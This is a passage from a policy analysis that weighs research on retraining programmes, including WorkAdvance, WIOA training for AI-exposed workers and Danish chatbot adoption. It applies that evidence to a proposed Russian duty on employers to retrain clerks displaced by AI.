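*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) is the broadest summary of such comparisons, covering 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for people out of work or on low incomes. About half the estimates were for training, and most of the rest were for job-search help and subsidised jobs. All the studies had a comparison group or some other correction for selection.

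| Time since the programme ended | Average effect on employment, percentage points | Median effect, percentage points | Estimates showing a statistically significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 40% |
| About two years | 5.4 | 3.0 | 52% |
| About three years | 8.7 | 4.9 | 61% |

The last column covers all the estimates, including those for earnings and for leaving benefits, while the other two use only studies that measured employment.

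Most of the improvement over time comes from training, while help with job searches has a steadier effect. People on a course look for work less, so at first they fall behind those who kept searching, but they overtake them later if the skills are useful. If a training period were added to redundancy notice, an official who checked the results six months later could easily conclude that the courses had failed because of this delay.

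If the 25 dismissed clerks all took a course with the average two-year effect, one or two more of them would be in work than otherwise. At 60,000 roubles a course, the fees would be about a million roubles for each extra person in work, or a little over a year of a clerk's wages. Retraining would fall far short of keeping all 25 employed, but it could still be good value if the job lasts, and after two years training does better than the average programme.

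In nearly a fifth of the one-year estimates, participants did significantly worse than the comparison group. Women and the long-term unemployed gained more than other groups. Programmes longer than nine months did no better than shorter ones. Most of the programmes ran in the 1990s and early 2000s, and about half the studies came from Germany and the Nordic countries.

### Training for vacancies that employers need to fill

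Training providers can improve their trainees' chances of finding work by first asking employers which workers they are short of. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examines WorkAdvance, a randomised trial of this approach. Between 2011 and 2013, four American organisations offered places at random to about half of some 2,500 low-income applicants. They trained participants for fields such as IT, health care, manufacturing and transport, helped them find a job and kept in touch afterwards. Most courses lasted a few months.

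In the second year after the draw, people offered a place earned 14 per cent more than those who were not. The gap was still 12 per cent in the seventh year. These figures include people who dropped out or never started, so the gain for those who finished was probably larger.

One of the most successful approaches to retraining did little for employment in the long run. After two years, people offered retraining were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be in work than the control group, but this advantage had disappeared by the fifth and sixth years. The lasting benefit was a better-paid job, which most of the control group did not get.

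Earnings gains depended heavily on the provider. Per Scholas, which taught IT in New York, raised second-year earnings by 26 per cent. Over five years its trainees earned about $28,700 more in total, for a net cost of under $4,500 each. Another New York provider, St Nick's Alliance, cost more and had little effect on earnings.

WorkAdvance also screened its applicants, who had to pass reading and maths tests, attend interviews and in some cases pass a drug test before they could enter the draw. The control group passed the same checks, so the comparison is fair, but the results apply to capable and motivated people. A legal right would cover everyone whose job changed or disappeared, so its average effect would probably be smaller.

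A trial like this can also miss harm to other people, because a trained applicant may take a job that someone else would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment with help for young job seekers, in which this happened in weak local labour markets but not in strong ones. In Russia, the risk depends on the occupation. Another marketing specialist would compete with many other applicants, while another welder would probably fill a post that is standing empty.

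### Can workers from AI-exposed jobs retrain?

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under WIOA and its predecessor between 2012 and 2023, and tracks both earnings and occupations for about 108,000 of them. Many of the trainees had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

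The researchers matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had a similar level of AI exposure. They also matched people on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. They did not match on earnings, but the two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand, which suggests that the groups were comparable.

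Over the three quarters after the course, trainees from highly exposed jobs earned about $1,470 a quarter, or roughly 14 per cent, more than their matches. Trainees from less exposed jobs gained about a third more. Among trainees from highly exposed jobs, those who aimed for a highly exposed occupation gained $1,039 a quarter, 29 per cent less than the group's average.

This last result suggests that people did better when they moved away from work that AI can do. It is not a warning against learning to use AI. The study calls an occupation "AI-intensive" if AI could do much of the work, so a cashier who trained as an office clerk would count as entering one. In a later revision with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues put the gain for workers from exposed jobs at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024, and attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations.

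Payroll is the easiest job for the dismissed invoice clerks to learn, but it is also office work that software can increasingly do. The American trainees often moved into very different work. According to Jacobs and Canedy, 16 per cent of those who found work after formal training became lorry drivers, and many others went into nursing and medical support.

Hyman and colleagues' main sample includes only people who had earnings in every quarter observed, before and after the course. They can therefore use it to estimate how much training raised the pay of people who found work, but not whether training helped them find it. The researchers say the effect on earnings is nearly the same without this restriction, but they followed people for only nine months and had occupation codes for barely a fifth of the training periods.

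Jacobs and Canedy are more sceptical about much the same programme. They examined about 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that under 5 per cent of participants had received formal training. Of all participants with suitable records, 27 per cent returned to their old occupation and 45 per cent to their old industry. More than three-quarters of those who trained earned more afterwards, but fewer than half moved into less routine work. The trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before they enrolled, so part of the rise was probably a recovery that would have happened anyway.

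These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nearly all the people in the larger set of records received only advice or help with job searches, so their return to old occupations is weak evidence about training. The main disagreement is over method. Jacobs and Canedy also tried matching, but concluded that it could not remove hidden differences between people who train and people who don't. They add that earlier American randomised trials found that public programmes did not significantly improve employment or earnings. Given this evidence, training probably raises earnings for workers from exposed jobs, but by much less than $1,470 a quarter.

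It is also unclear how far the result depends on the American labour market of 2021 to 2023, when employers were badly short of staff. Hyman and colleagues found that most of the gains came in the most recent years. Card and colleagues, by contrast, found across countries that programmes worked better in recessions. Russia has a labour shortage now and may have job cuts in 2027, so neither finding is a safe basis for a forecast.

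### AI training for people who keep their jobs

For the 15 remaining clerks, the best evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accountants, office clerks and software developers.

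Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbot and trained people to use it, 93 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28 per cent did so every day. Where employers did none of these things, about 40 per cent had used one at work and about 7 per cent did so every day. Workers in the first group were also about twice as likely to take on new tasks, such as checking output, because of chatbots.

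Chatbots had not affected average pay or hours by the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. The estimates rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or lose workers at different rates from other workplaces, even when they also provided training.

The separate effect of training is unknown because the employers introduced it together with encouragement and new software. And if chatbots were not yet eliminating jobs, training had no losses to prevent. The survey also predates systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, which threaten a clerk's job more than a chatbot that drafts emails does. The survey therefore doesn't prove that AI training is pointless, as an employer could argue, or that trained workers are safe, as a union could.

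To test whether retraining keeps workers employed, a company introducing the same AI system in 50 offices could train the staff of 25 offices, chosen at random, before the system arrives, then compare how many staff in each group are still employed there two years later. A large employer with a detailed collective agreement, such as Russian Railways, could run this test.

### The skills may soon be out of date

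A good argument against long courses on one product is that a company could pay for a month's training on a system that its supplier replaces before the end of the year. The argument is weak against short courses, because little training is wasted if the software changes after a two-day course. A duty to retrain workers whenever an employer introduces new technology would also apply to the next system.

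People who retrain for a new occupation take a bigger risk. Per Scholas taught computer repair in the early 2000s and had moved to broader IT skills by the time of WorkAdvance. It got good results both times, but IT is now among the occupations most exposed to AI in Russia. A Russian programme would do better to copy how Per Scholas chose its subjects than to copy the subjects.

### Older workers gain less

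Card and colleagues found smaller effects for older participants, and Jacobs and Canedy found that success became less common with age. Older people have fewer working years left to use a new skill, and employers may be reluctant to hire them whatever their training. They also tend to start at a greater disadvantage. In the American records, nearly 89 per cent of participants approaching retirement had no job when they entered the programme, compared with 79 per cent of those aged 20.

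If the aim is to get as many people as possible into work, this weakens the case for giving older people priority for retraining, as Kavshar and Samylin have proposed. It may strengthen the case for training them before they lose their jobs. A 58-year-old clerk who learns the new system does not have to find a new employer, and a short course can pay for itself before she retires. This inference is sensible, but the studies of unemployed people do not test it.

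### A duty could discourage hiring

Employers can draw on an argument by the economist Gary Becker, which *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) summarises. If a skill is equally useful at every firm and firms compete freely for staff, a trained worker can demand a higher wage from any of them. A firm that paid for the training would get nothing back, so workers pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. A law that put the cost on employers could therefore lead them to offer lower wages or hire fewer people.

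Real labour markets are less competitive than that. Katz and colleagues explain that when changing jobs is difficult, employers can pay workers less than they produce and recover some of the cost of training them. Employers still train too little, because part of the benefit goes to whichever firm hires the worker next. A duty to retrain, or a fund that all employers pay into, could then make up the shortfall in training without reducing hiring much.

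The likely harm depends on how much the training costs. The month-long course priced earlier, including wages, would cost almost 15 per cent of what an invoice clerk earns in a year. An employer facing that cost with every new system would hesitate to hire. Two days of instruction would cost a small fraction of that, and many employers expect to provide some training anyway. In an experiment described in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), 76 per cent of firms planned further training for their staff, and information about automation raised the share by about five points, though the firms may not have carried out their plans.

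The Danish employers who provided training did not hire fewer people, but they had chosen to provide it. Only evidence from a compulsory scheme could show whether employers hire fewer people when they have to provide training.

A universal duty to retrain would also fund courses for some people who do not need them. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI are better placed than the typical worker to find another job. Russia may differ, but an office manager with savings and good contacts probably needs less help than a clerk in a small town.

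### It does nothing for people who are never hired

There is no good reply to this objection, and Humlum and Vestergaard give a reason to doubt that rules for companies introducing AI would address the problem at all. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but companies that adopted chatbots did not cause the Danish fall. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in 2024, so this may have changed.

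Young people need a way into a first job, and there is evidence that a programme can provide one. Year Up, an American scheme, gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, often at a large company. Katz and colleagues report that in a randomised trial with more than 2,500 participants, those offered a place earned 34 per cent more in the fifth year than those who were not. The programme is expensive, at about $23,000 a person, and selective. For a 22-year-old looking for a first office job, Chernogaev's own July proposal for internships is more useful than the October demand.
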